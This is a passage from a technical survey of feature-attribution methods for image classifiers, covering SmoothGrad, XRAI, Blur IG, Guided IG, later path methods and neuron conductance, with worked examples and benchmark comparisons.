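The function on the right is the network's average score over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that this works only if the gradients keep their signs. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the ripple example, the upward and downward slopes would no longer cancel, and $x_2$ would get about 6.4.

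SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness, since a gradient is a rate of change and not a share of the score. It also does not solve saturation unless the noise is wide enough to reach inputs where the function slopes. Take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a feature that ranges from 0 to 2. Noise of 20% of that range has a standard deviation of 0.4, so only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives the feature about 0.006, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it the full rise of 1.

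Smilkov and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients by calculating integrated gradients for each noisy copy of an image and averaging the maps. They found the result clearer than integrated gradients alone. With 50 copies and 50 steps per copy, this takes 2,500 gradient calculations. With a fixed baseline, the averaged attributions add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the baseline score, so they no longer account exactly for the original image's score.

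### The link to expected gradients

SmoothGrad also resembles expected gradients, the average of integrated gradients over many baselines, when the baselines are noisy copies of the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* derives the connection by writing each baseline as $x' = x + \varepsilon$. The difference $x - x'$ is then $-\varepsilon$, and the points on the line between the two are $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, so

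$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\,\alpha}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

(The article's version leaves out the minus sign.) A common variant of SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the noisy input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Both formulas average gradients near the image. Expected gradients takes them at random points between the image and its noisy copy, while SmoothGrad takes them at the noisy copy itself. The factors multiplying the gradients also differ, which matters more than the article suggests. In a linear model, SmoothGrad's variant gives feature $i$ its weight times its value, $w_ix_i$. Expected gradients gives every feature zero, because it multiplies each weight by the difference between the image and its noisy copy,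 which averages to zero.

The article gives another possible reason why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost identical, so a network can rely on one and ignore the others. Independent noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so the map has to score each pixel separately. But the network has already finished training, so noise can't make it learn to use other pixels. At most, the noisy images activate different units in the network.

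### Later theory

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the average as a Taylor series, which for one feature is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[f'(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

The left side of the expansion is the gradient smoothed with a bell curve, and the series is another way to write it. Seo and colleagues instead read the series as SmoothGrad adding higher-order derivatives to the plain gradient, with no term that does any smoothing. The series also fits ReLU networks badly. In a network of only linear layers and ReLUs, every derivative above the first is zero between the kinks, so all the correction terms vanish. Noise still changes the average gradient there, because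 it moves the input across kinks. Seo and colleagues defend the expansion by arguing that neural networks can approximate smooth functions.

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) analyse SmoothGrad using the theory of mollification, which smooths a rough function by averaging it over a small neighbourhood. They prove that SmoothGrad's map converges as the number of samples grows. The limit depends only on the shape and width of the averaging window, while the sampling method affects how quickly the map converges.

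They compared the bell curve with four other window shapes, and none of the five was best on all four measures. All five scored higher than the plain gradient on locating the object, at 0.67 to 0.70 compared with 0.64. They scored lower on sparseness, which rewards maps that concentrate on a few pixels, at about 0.51 or 0.52 compared with 0.56.

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, by the same researchers (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes a practical flaw. Noise can push a pixel outside the range of valid values. If a pixel is black, about half of its noisy values are darker than black. With 20% noise on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 12.62% of noisy pixel values were out of range, and every photograph was affected. Taking more samples does not help, because the new samples go out of range just as often.

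Their remedy, AdaptGrad, sets the noise separately for each pixel so that at least 95% of its noisy values stay within range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22, a pixel at 0.9 gets about 0.045, and a pixel at either end of the scale gets none. The team acknowledge that pixels with little added noise may keep more of the original speckle.

The measured gains were small. On VGG16, another image classifier, sparseness was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. The team acknowledge that such scores measure an explanation's quality only indirectly.

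### How the noise level changes the ranking

The choice of noise level can change which features a map shows as important. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) use signal processing to explain this, breaking the model down into waves of different frequencies. A high frequency here means that the output changes quickly as a pixel's value changes, not that the picture has fine detail. Taking the gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency, while averaging over noise suppresses the high frequencies. Together, the two steps leave a band of frequencies, and the noise level determines where that band lies.

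In the ripple example, the model and the input are the same at all four noise levels, and $x_1$ always gets 1. $x_2$ gets 10 without noise, 6.1 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 1.4 at 0.002, where it still ranks first. At 0.003 it gets 0.1 and ranks below $x_1$.

Mehrpanah and colleagues made maps of ImageNet photographs for the classifier ResNet-50, using a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. The maps change visibly with the noise level. They warn that people are tempted to adjust the settings until the map matches what they expected to see. Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level of 10% to 20% by looking at maps. To reduce the freedom to choose settings this way, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a rule for calculating the noise level and a way to combine maps from several levels.

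### XRAI's two-pixel test

XRAI averages the attributions after they are computed, without changing the image. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a case where integrated gradients seems to fail on single pixels, and proposes an axiom based on perturbation. If setting feature $i$ to zero while the other features stay fixed lowers the output by $\Delta y$, then the feature's attribution should be at least some small positive fraction of $\Delta y$.

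To test this, they invented classifiers for two-pixel images. The score is 1 when both pixels have the value 127. Elsewhere it follows a smooth surface fitted through random heights between 0 and 0.5 on a 20 by 20 grid. At the peak, any noticeable change to either pixel makes the score drop sharply, so both pixels are essential.

Plain gradients and gradient times input give both pixels zero because the surface is flat at its highest point. Integrated gradients gives the two pixels a nonzero total, but in some of the random landscapes one pixel gets zero. For example, suppose the score is 0 at the baseline and 0.3 at the foot of the peak, and the final climb adds 0.35 to each pixel's attribution. If the earlier part of the line contributed −0.35 to $x_1$ and 0.65 to $x_2$, their total attributions are 0 and 1.

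This does not violate sensitivity (a), because both pixels differ from the baseline. The right gloves in the glove example also got zero.

Kapishnikov and colleagues object that an essential pixel's attribution should not depend on how the network behaves far from the image. Yang and colleagues later made a similar complaint about distant baselines. The reply to both is that the part of the line far from the image matters if the question is how the score rose from its value at the baseline.

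The two attributions are unreliable separately, but their sum always equals the rise from the baseline to the peak. Kapishnikov and colleagues took this as a reason to add up attributions over regions. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attributions for "cat" included positive and negative pixels on both animals, but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog. The toy example supports using regions less well than it seems to, because completeness fixes the total only for the whole image. If the two pixels were two regions, one of them could still get zero.

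### The XRAI algorithm

XRAI first divides the image into segments of similar colour, using a standard segmentation program. It runs the program at six scales, from small segments to large, and pools the results to avoid depending on a single division. Each pixel therefore belongs to several overlapping segments. XRAI then drops segments smaller than 20 pixels. It widens the others by 5 pixels because attributions on the two sides of an edge often belong together.

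XRAI then calculates integrated gradients twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. For a photograph of a black beetle, the map made with the black baseline alone left out the middle of the insect, while the map made with both baselines included it. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred this pair to random baselines because it gives the same map every time.

*XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions* argues that using a black and a white baseline together gives every pixel an equal chance of attribution. For a pixel value $x_i$ between 0 and 1, the distances to black and white are $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$, which add up to 1. But the integrated gradients formula uses the signed differences, $x_i - 0$ and $x_i - 1$, which have opposite signs. In a linear model, a mid-grey pixel with weight $w$ gets $0.5w$ from the black baseline and $-0.5w$ from the white one, and these cancel.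 The pair then acts like a single grey baseline. In a real network, the average gradients along the paths from the two baselines differ, so the cancellation is usually only partial.

XRAI then builds up a mask, starting from nothing. For each segment, it adds up the attributions of the pixels that are not yet in the mask and divides by the number of those pixels:

$$\text{gain}(s) = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

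Here $s$ is the segment, $M$ is the current mask, $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment outside the mask. XRAI adds the segment with the largest gain to the mask and repeats until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

Suppose a 400-pixel segment has a total attribution of 0.8, and a 100-pixel segment inside it accounts for 0.4. The small segment has the higher gain, 0.004 per pixel against 0.002, so it joins first. The rest of the large segment now has 0.4 spread over 300 pixels, or about 0.0013 per pixel, so a separate segment with 0.0015 per pixel would join next.

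XRAI ranks regions by the order in which segments join, and a user can display as much of the ranking as they like. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area showed one bird and the top 10% showed both. Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as a layer on top of integrated gradients that makes the attributions easier to read without changing them.

### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues also designed a way to score saliency maps. It starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the order the map ranks them. The network classifies the image at each stage. If the map is good, the network's performance should recover early.

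The resulting plots are called performance information curves. The horizontal axis shows how much information the partly sharp image contains, which the team estimate from its compressed file size relative to that of the original. The vertical axis shows either the network's accuracy over all the images or the probability of the original class (the softmax output) as a fraction of its value for the untouched photograph. The score is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

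The main alternative to XRAI was GradCAM. It multiplies each feature map in a network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the results, keeps only the positive values, and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. The table shows the scores on ImageNet photographs for two classifiers.

| Ranking method | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy |
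|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.720 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.728 |
| GradCAM | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.601 | 0.634 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.595 | 0.638 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Plain gradient | 0.480 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Edge detector | 0.403 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Gradient times input | 0.298 | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.392 |
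| Random order | 0.278 | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.473 |

XRAI and GradCAM perform similarly, and both do much better than the pixel methods. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that XRAI outperforms every other method, but GradCAM leads on the softmax curve for ResNet-50.

The lower rows raise doubts about the measure. An edge detector uses no information about the network, yet on ResNet-50 it beats both the plain gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline on accuracy. Gradient times input does worse than a random order on the same network. Maps score well on the curves if they restore recognisable parts of a picture, and outlines are recognisable whether or not the map reflects how the network works.

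The horizontal axis also helps region methods. The team measured file size instead of area because they thought area would unfairly penalise methods that produce connected regions. Sharp pixels scattered over a blurred image probably compress badly, so a speckled map increases the file size quickly. Favouring connected regions may be reasonable, since people find them easier to read, but it means that part of XRAI's lead comes from how the score treats scattered pixels.

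XRAI had a clearer advantage in a test of localization, which compares maps with hand-marked outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. On a measure of how well the map separates object pixels from the rest, XRAI scored 0.836, GradCAM 0.742, and integrated gradients 0.729 with black and white baselines and 0.710 with a black baseline alone. XRAI also had the lowest average error, 0.149 against GradCAM's 0.194.

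In the team's examples, GradCAM tended to highlight a circular area around one spot, and with two objects it sometimes highlighted the space between them. XRAI could highlight both objects and follow their outlines closely. But XRAI divides the photograph into segments by colour before the network is involved, so its map will tend to have the shape of an object even if the network used only a small piece of it.

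### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could tell in advance whether the speckle reflects how a network classifies images or comes from something more superficial. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* described the same uncertainty but still smoothed its maps to make them easier to interpret.

One reason to keep the speckle is that rapid fluctuations are real properties of a network. Attackers use pixels with unusually large gradients to build adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see that make a network give the wrong answer. Someone studying that weakness needs the gradient at the actual image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with blurring and GradCAM as methods that improve the look of a map by explaining a smoother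 substitute for the network, which may behave differently. If adding noise changes the network's answer, SmoothGrad explains a function that does not give the prediction in question.

Averaging over regions can also hide pixels that matter. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a balloon in which some areas with large pixel attributions drop out of XRAI's map because their positive and negative values nearly cancel. If those values are noise, this is an improvement. But if half of a region really raises the score by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the region will rank no higher than one whose pixels have no effect. XRAI similarly understates isolated pixels that a network relies on, because it averages each pixel's attribution with its neighbours'.

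Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of smoothing. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. The overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map (shared pixels as a fraction of all pixels in either set) was 6% for plain gradients. With 15% noise and 100 samples, it rose to 12%. Smoothing raised the overlap for integrated gradients from 9% to 16%. It also helped in most comparisons between networks with different designs.

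The smoothed maps depended less on chance differences in training, although most of the top pixels still differed. They also moved further from the original maps as the noise increased. Ye and Farnia call this a loss of fidelity, meaning fidelity to the unsmoothed map. It would make the maps less accurate about the network only if the unsmoothed map were correct.

The right amount of smoothing seems to depend on the task. A scientist who wants to learn which parts of a retinal photograph are signs of anaemia needs a pattern that would appear again if someone retrained the network. But smoothing may remove patterns peculiar to one network, which an engineer needs to see to understand why that network misclassified a particular image.

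## Blur IG and Guided IG, which change the path

SmoothGrad and XRAI reduce the speckle in a saliency map by averaging. Two other methods from Google, Blur IG and Guided IG, are designed to prevent it by replacing the straight line from the baseline to the input with a different path. Blur IG's path starts with a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided IG's path is built step by step using the network's gradients.

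### Blur IG

*Attribution in Scale and Space* uses Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. If $z(u,v)$ is the value of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, the image at blur level $t$ is

$$L_t(u,v) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n}\frac{1}{2\pi t}\,e^{-(m^2+n^2)/2t}\;z(u-m,\,v-n)$$

The width of the blur, in pixels, is $\sigma = \sqrt{t}$. Blur IG adds up gradients as the blur falls from infinity to zero:

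$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u,v) = \int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial f(L_t)}{\partial L_t(u,v)}\,\frac{\partial L_t(u,v)}{\partial t}\,dt$$

The second factor, the rate at which a pixel changes as the blur grows, follows the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\nabla^2 L_t$$

(The paper's scale parameter is $2t$, so its version has ¼ instead of ½.) The Laplacian, $\nabla^2 L_t$, measures how far a pixel lies below the average of its neighbours. A bright dot among dark pixels therefore loses brightness, as a hot spot loses heat. The Laplacian of a blurred image is also a standard edge detector. At each blur level, a pixel gets credit only if it affects the score and stands out from its surroundings.

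### Why Gaussian blur

The argument for this path comes from scale-space theory, which studies how images change as fine detail disappears. Its causality axiom requires that no bright peak gets brighter and no dark valley gets darker as the blur grows, so the path should only remove structure. If blurring added structure, the score might change in response, and the attribution would describe a feature that the photograph does not contain.

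Fading to black breaks this axiom because it makes dark valleys darker, although it creates no new peaks or valleys. A random noise baseline does create new ones. In a photograph of a starfish, integrated gradients with this baseline highlighted areas well away from the animal.

Gaussian blur satisfies the axiom because every neighbour of a peak is darker, so diffusion can only lower the peak. It is also the only blur that meets all of these conditions:

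- It uses the same weights everywhere in the image, and they are symmetric.
- Blurring by $t_1$ and then by $t_2$ gives the same result as blurring once by $t_1 + t_2$.
- The image changes continuously with the blur level.
- Causality holds.

A box blur gives every pixel in a square equal weight. It fails the second condition because applying it twice produces weights that taper towards the edges.

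But the axiom only concerns peaks of brightness, so blurring can remove detail and still add evidence for another class. The network often classified blurred photographs of lemons as "ping-pong ball". As a violin recording was blurred, an audio network's top prediction changed to a synthesizer, then a singing bowl, and eventually silence. The paper treats these plausible mistakes as a sign that the path is natural.

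Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the uniqueness claim in the Blur IG paper by requiring non-decreasing positivity, which only averages of monotone paths satisfy. Blur paths are often not monotone, so the repaired theorem does not generally cover Blur IG. For example, a dark line across a small white patch on a black wall first gets brighter as the patch blurs into it, then darker as the black wall blurs in too.

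### The scale at which a network recognises an object

Because the path runs from coarse to fine, a user can see which level of detail raised the score. *Attribution in Scale and Space* compares two ImageNet classes. Most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" arose between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels, and most of the credit for "maltese dog" between 3 and 0. The bridges and dogs fill similar shares of their photographs, so size does not explain the difference. The likely reason is that telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail such as fur, whereas an arch is recognisable from its outline.

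A single saliency map from the straight line does not provide this information, but obtaining it takes extra computation. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, plotted the images along both paths and found that the blurred photograph barely changed until roughly the last 10% of the steps, so most of the gradient calculations used nearly identical images.

### Does Blur IG need a baseline?

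Blur IG's path starts at the fully blurred image, although the paper lists the absence of a baseline as one of the method's advantages. By completeness, the attributions add up to the score for the photograph minus the score for the blurred image.

Suppose a picture has two pixels with values 1 and 3, and blurring draws them together until both are 2. Blur IG's path then runs from (2, 2) to (1, 3). For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, Blur IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of −2.5 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1.5, which add up to −1 because the output falls from 4 to 3. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel 1.5.

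Blur IG replaces the choice of a baseline colour with the choice of a maximum blur. The Blur IG paper advises making this blur large enough that the resulting image contains no information. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, a paper on another path method, list Blur IG's baseline as "blurred image". Blur IG differs from integrated gradients with a blurred baseline only in the path between the two images.

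Starting from a blurred image still helps with dark objects. A black pixel on a whale usually becomes lighter under heavy blur, so it can receive credit. It can receive credit even if its value is the same at both ends of the path, as long as it changes in between.

### Tests of Blur IG

To check whether the path is natural, the Blur IG team recorded the last wrong label the network predicted before settling on the right one, for 50 photographs in each of 100 classes. They measured how far apart the two labels were in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients with a noise baseline. A test of whether the gap exceeded 0.25 was narrowly significant, with a statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. WordNet distance is also an odd measure of resemblance, since it places a lemon closer to a jackfruit, the most common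 wrong label on the straight-line path, than to a ping-pong ball.

The team also ran the localization test from the XRAI paper. On ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.738, just above integrated gradients with black and white baselines and far below XRAI's 0.836. On 141 retinal photographs, Blur IG scored highest, but only 0.003 above integrated gradients with a black baseline, which did better on a second measure.

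One example is more persuasive than these averages. For a carton that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the label on the packaging, while GradCAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the carton. The team found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour but without the label as "water jug". These classifications support Blur IG's map because they suggest that the network used the label to identify the eggnog.

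Blur IG is biased towards the outlines of objects. In a photograph of a baboon, it emphasised the outline of the head and limbs, whereas integrated gradients emphasised light areas or the pink face, depending on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also reports that Blur IG's attributions concentrate along the silhouettes of objects.

### How noise builds up along the straight line

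*Guided Integrated Gradients* explains the speckle differently. Along the line from a black image to a photograph, the paper compared the overall size of the gradient with the rate at which the score changes. The gradient was larger by an order of magnitude. In the paper's example, the score hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, but the gradients stayed large.

Suppose two background pixels each rise by 1 along the line, and their gradients are 5 and −5 over the last 70% of it and zero before that. Their effects on the score cancel at every point, but the first pixel gets an attribution of 3.5 and the second gets −3.5, so both stand out on the map.

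The team found that the gradients at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so a pixel's errors accumulate instead of averaging out. They also found images very close to the line with much higher or lower scores, which is why the gradients along the line are so steep.

Miglani and colleagues had dealt with the flat part of the line by leaving it out. Guided IG keeps the whole path but tries to route it around the steep areas. Ideally, the path $\gamma$ would minimise

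$$\sum_{i}\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\right|dt$$

The formula adds up the absolute values of all contributions along the path. Completeness fixes the signed total, so a path has a lower absolute total when fewer contributions cancel. But real evidence for and against a class also cancels, and the formula penalizes this in the same way as noise.

### The Guided IG algorithm

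Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG makes the cheapest move available at each step:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move these pixels towards their final values until the total remaining distance, summed over all pixels, has fallen by one step's share. If they all arrive too early, pick the next 10% and continue.
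4. Add each pixel's gradient times the distance it moved to its attribution.

With 200 steps, each step covers 1/200 of the distance from the baseline to the photograph. The pixels with the steepest gradients change last.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$ shows how this affects the attributions. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2. At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. If the algorithm moves only the feature with the smallest gradient, it moves $x_2$ first. The gradient for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which is still 0, so the attribution to $x_2$ is 0. The algorithm then moves $x_1$, whose gradient is now 2, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 2. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

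Guided IG therefore produces cleaner maps partly by construction, since it moves each pixel when that pixel's gradient is relatively small. It can also give no credit to a feature that matters, such as $x_2$, without which the output would be 1 instead of 2.

Images halfway along the path contain some pixels at their final values and others that are still black. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about such mixtures when they argued against switching pixels on one at a time. To limit the problem, a user can make the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. Guided IG then runs separately on each stretch between anchors. More anchors bring the result closer to integrated gradients.

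Guided IG needs about as many gradient calculations as integrated gradients does with the same number of steps. But each step depends on the one before, so a computer cannot process the steps for one image in parallel, though it can still process several images at once.

### What survives when the path depends on the model

The Guided IG paper's section on axioms lists completeness, both sensitivity axioms, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance. Completeness and sensitivity (b) hold as they do for any path method. The path depends only on the function's gradients, so two networks that compute the same function get the same path. Each pixel's value moves only toward its input value, so a pixel that equals its baseline still gets zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline.

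Linearity is missing from the list, and the paper leaves additivity, the main part of linearity, for further study. Guided IG is not additive on the small model, which is the sum of two simpler models, $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$. For $x_1$ alone, Guided IG gives (1, 0). For $x_1x_2$ alone, the two gradients are equal at the start, so the features move together and get (0.5, 0.5). The sum is (1.5, 0.5), but Guided IG gives (2, 0) for the combined model.

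Guided IG does not satisfy linearity because it gives each model its own path. In an ensemble of five networks, for example, the average of the Guided IG maps is not generally the Guided IG map of the average prediction. Blur IG keeps linearity because its path depends only on the image.

### Results for Guided IG

The table shows how well each method's map separates marked regions from the rest of the image, using a black baseline for methods that need one. The ImageNet results are for an Inception network. Open Images is another collection of labelled photographs.

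| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| GradCAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

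With 20 anchors, which the paper recommends as a reasonable default, Guided IG beats integrated gradients and Blur IG in all three columns. Without anchors, Guided IG does worse than an edge detector on the retinal photographs, so an unconstrained path, which helps on natural photographs, can badly degrade attributions on medical images. On the performance information curves for the same ImageNet network, Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546, compared with 0.499 for integrated gradients and 0.739 for GradCAM.

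The team also devised a test that follows a loop from a photograph through two random points and back. They added up the attributions from the three segments and counted any difference from zero as error. Guided IG's squared error was about four to five times smaller than that of integrated gradients on two networks, and 3.6 times smaller on a third. But a method can lower this error just by giving smaller attributions.

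Singhi and Kumari compared the three path methods on ten ImageNet classifiers, using more than 30,000 photographs for each. In an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of attribution, Guided IG beat integrated gradients on eight of the ten classifiers, but it did worse on all ten when measured by the accuracy version of the performance information curves. Blur IG beat integrated gradients on four classifiers in the insertion test and nine on the curves. Its insertion score was 0.039 on VGG16 and 0.256 on VGG19, although the two networks have almost the same design. The results vary so much between tests and classifiers that they give little reason to prefer any of the paths.

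They also noticed that Guided IG's maps looked very different when the same calculation ran on a graphics card instead of an ordinary processor. When they compressed the photographs slightly, its maps changed more than those of the other two methods. A plausible reason is that a tiny change in the gradients changes which pixels fall in the lowest 10%, so every later step starts from a different image.

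### Later paths

IG², by Zhuo and Ge, builds the path backwards from the photograph. It repeatedly adjusts the photograph so that the network's internal representation of it moves towards that of an image from another class. The adjusted images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for locating objects, against 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for integrated gradients. Its list of axioms omits linearity. Its path satisfies implementation invariance only if two networks have the same internal representations as well as the same outputs, which is a weaker guarantee than the original axiom.

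Manifold path methods try to keep every intermediate image realistic. Manifold integrated gradients, as *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it, replaces the straight line with the shortest curve on a surface that represents the data. This answers a common objection to the straight line, but the measured benefit is tiny. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares methods by subtracting a deletion score from an insertion score. On ImageNet with the network ResNet18, the manifold method scored 0.160 and integrated gradients scored 0.159.

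Spectral integrated gradients (2026) uses singular value decomposition to separate the difference between baseline and photograph into layers. It adds the layers with the most contrast first and fine detail last. On the same ImageNet test, it scored 0.342, ahead of Blur IG at 0.312 and Guided IG at 0.251, and took only about 16% longer than integrated gradients. It led in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. A theorem guarantees that the first few layers give the best simple approximation of the image difference, but the paper notes that this does not make the attributions faithful to the network.

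*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) follows the network's average output over a cloud of random images that starts broad and gradually narrows around the photograph. With integrated gradients, a bump in the model's output near the baseline can change the attribution of every input that lies behind it. Murphy and Shrestha call this effect a shadow, and it motivates their method. Averaging over a broad cloud weakens the effect but does not remove it.

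On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their method scored 0.234 in a test that ranks pixels by positive attribution, against 0.104 for Guided IG and 0.085 for Blur IG. When the test ignored the signs of the attributions, Blur IG was slightly ahead. Their method takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients. Its attributions add up to a change in the average score, so they do not account exactly for the score of the photograph itself.

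*FRInGe* lists more proposals, including paths that follow adversarial changes to the image and shortest curves under a distance that the network defines.

### Whether one path is right

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the choice of baseline from the choice of path. If the two endpoints stay fixed, a new path can increase one pixel's attribution only by reducing the total attribution of the others. The path affects the attributions only when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another, so it makes no difference if the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

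In the model $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the straight-line path splits the credit for the product equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while Guided IG gives all of it to $x_1$. The function itself does not determine which split is correct.

Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether curved paths are worth using. They used two generative models, which turn noise into realistic images, to produce paths from noise to each photograph. They compared each path with a straight line between the same endpoints, in 48 statistical tests per model. For one model, the straight line did better in 33 tests and worse in 3. For the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the rest. They did not test manifold paths.

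Changing the baseline had a larger effect. A straight line from a single random noise image scored 0.127 in their deletion test, where lower is better. With about the same number of steps, Blur IG scored 0.203 and Guided IG with a black baseline scored 0.227. Averaging the straight-line results over 16 noise images lowered the score to 0.090. The test may favour noise baselines, because it replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, and the noise also averages to grey.

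The case for any one path is weak. Blur IG is justified by axioms about images, Guided IG by an objective about gradients, and the manifold methods by realism. These are reasonable preferences, but none establishes how interacting pixels should share credit, and the tests rank the paths differently. A user can learn more by running two or three paths from the same baseline. If a pixel's attribution changes a lot between paths and the calculations are accurate, much of its credit comes from interactions with other pixels.

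## Attributing to units inside the network

A map of the input shows which pixels or words contributed to a score, but not how the network used them. To study that, researchers use almost the same integral to divide the score among the network's internal units, such as single neurons, groups of neurons, or the connections between them.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, follow the attribution of each input feature as it flows through the network. They call the part that passes through a hidden neuron its conductance. For a neuron with activation (output value) $y$, the part that comes from feature $i$ is

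$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{y}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first is how fast the score changes with the neuron's output, and the second is how fast that output changes with the feature. Summing over all features gives the neuron's total conductance.

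Suppose a layer has neurons $y_1$ to $y_m$ and no connection bypasses it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The conductances for feature $i$ therefore add up to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$, and the total conductances of the layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so completeness holds at every such layer.

For example, a network could compute $x_1x_2$ with two hidden neurons, $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output $(y_1^2 - y_2^2)/4$. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the conductances are:

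| | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $y_1$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron $y_2$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Both neurons (integrated gradients) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The bottom row is the same for every network that computes $x_1x_2$, but the other rows depend on how this network does it.

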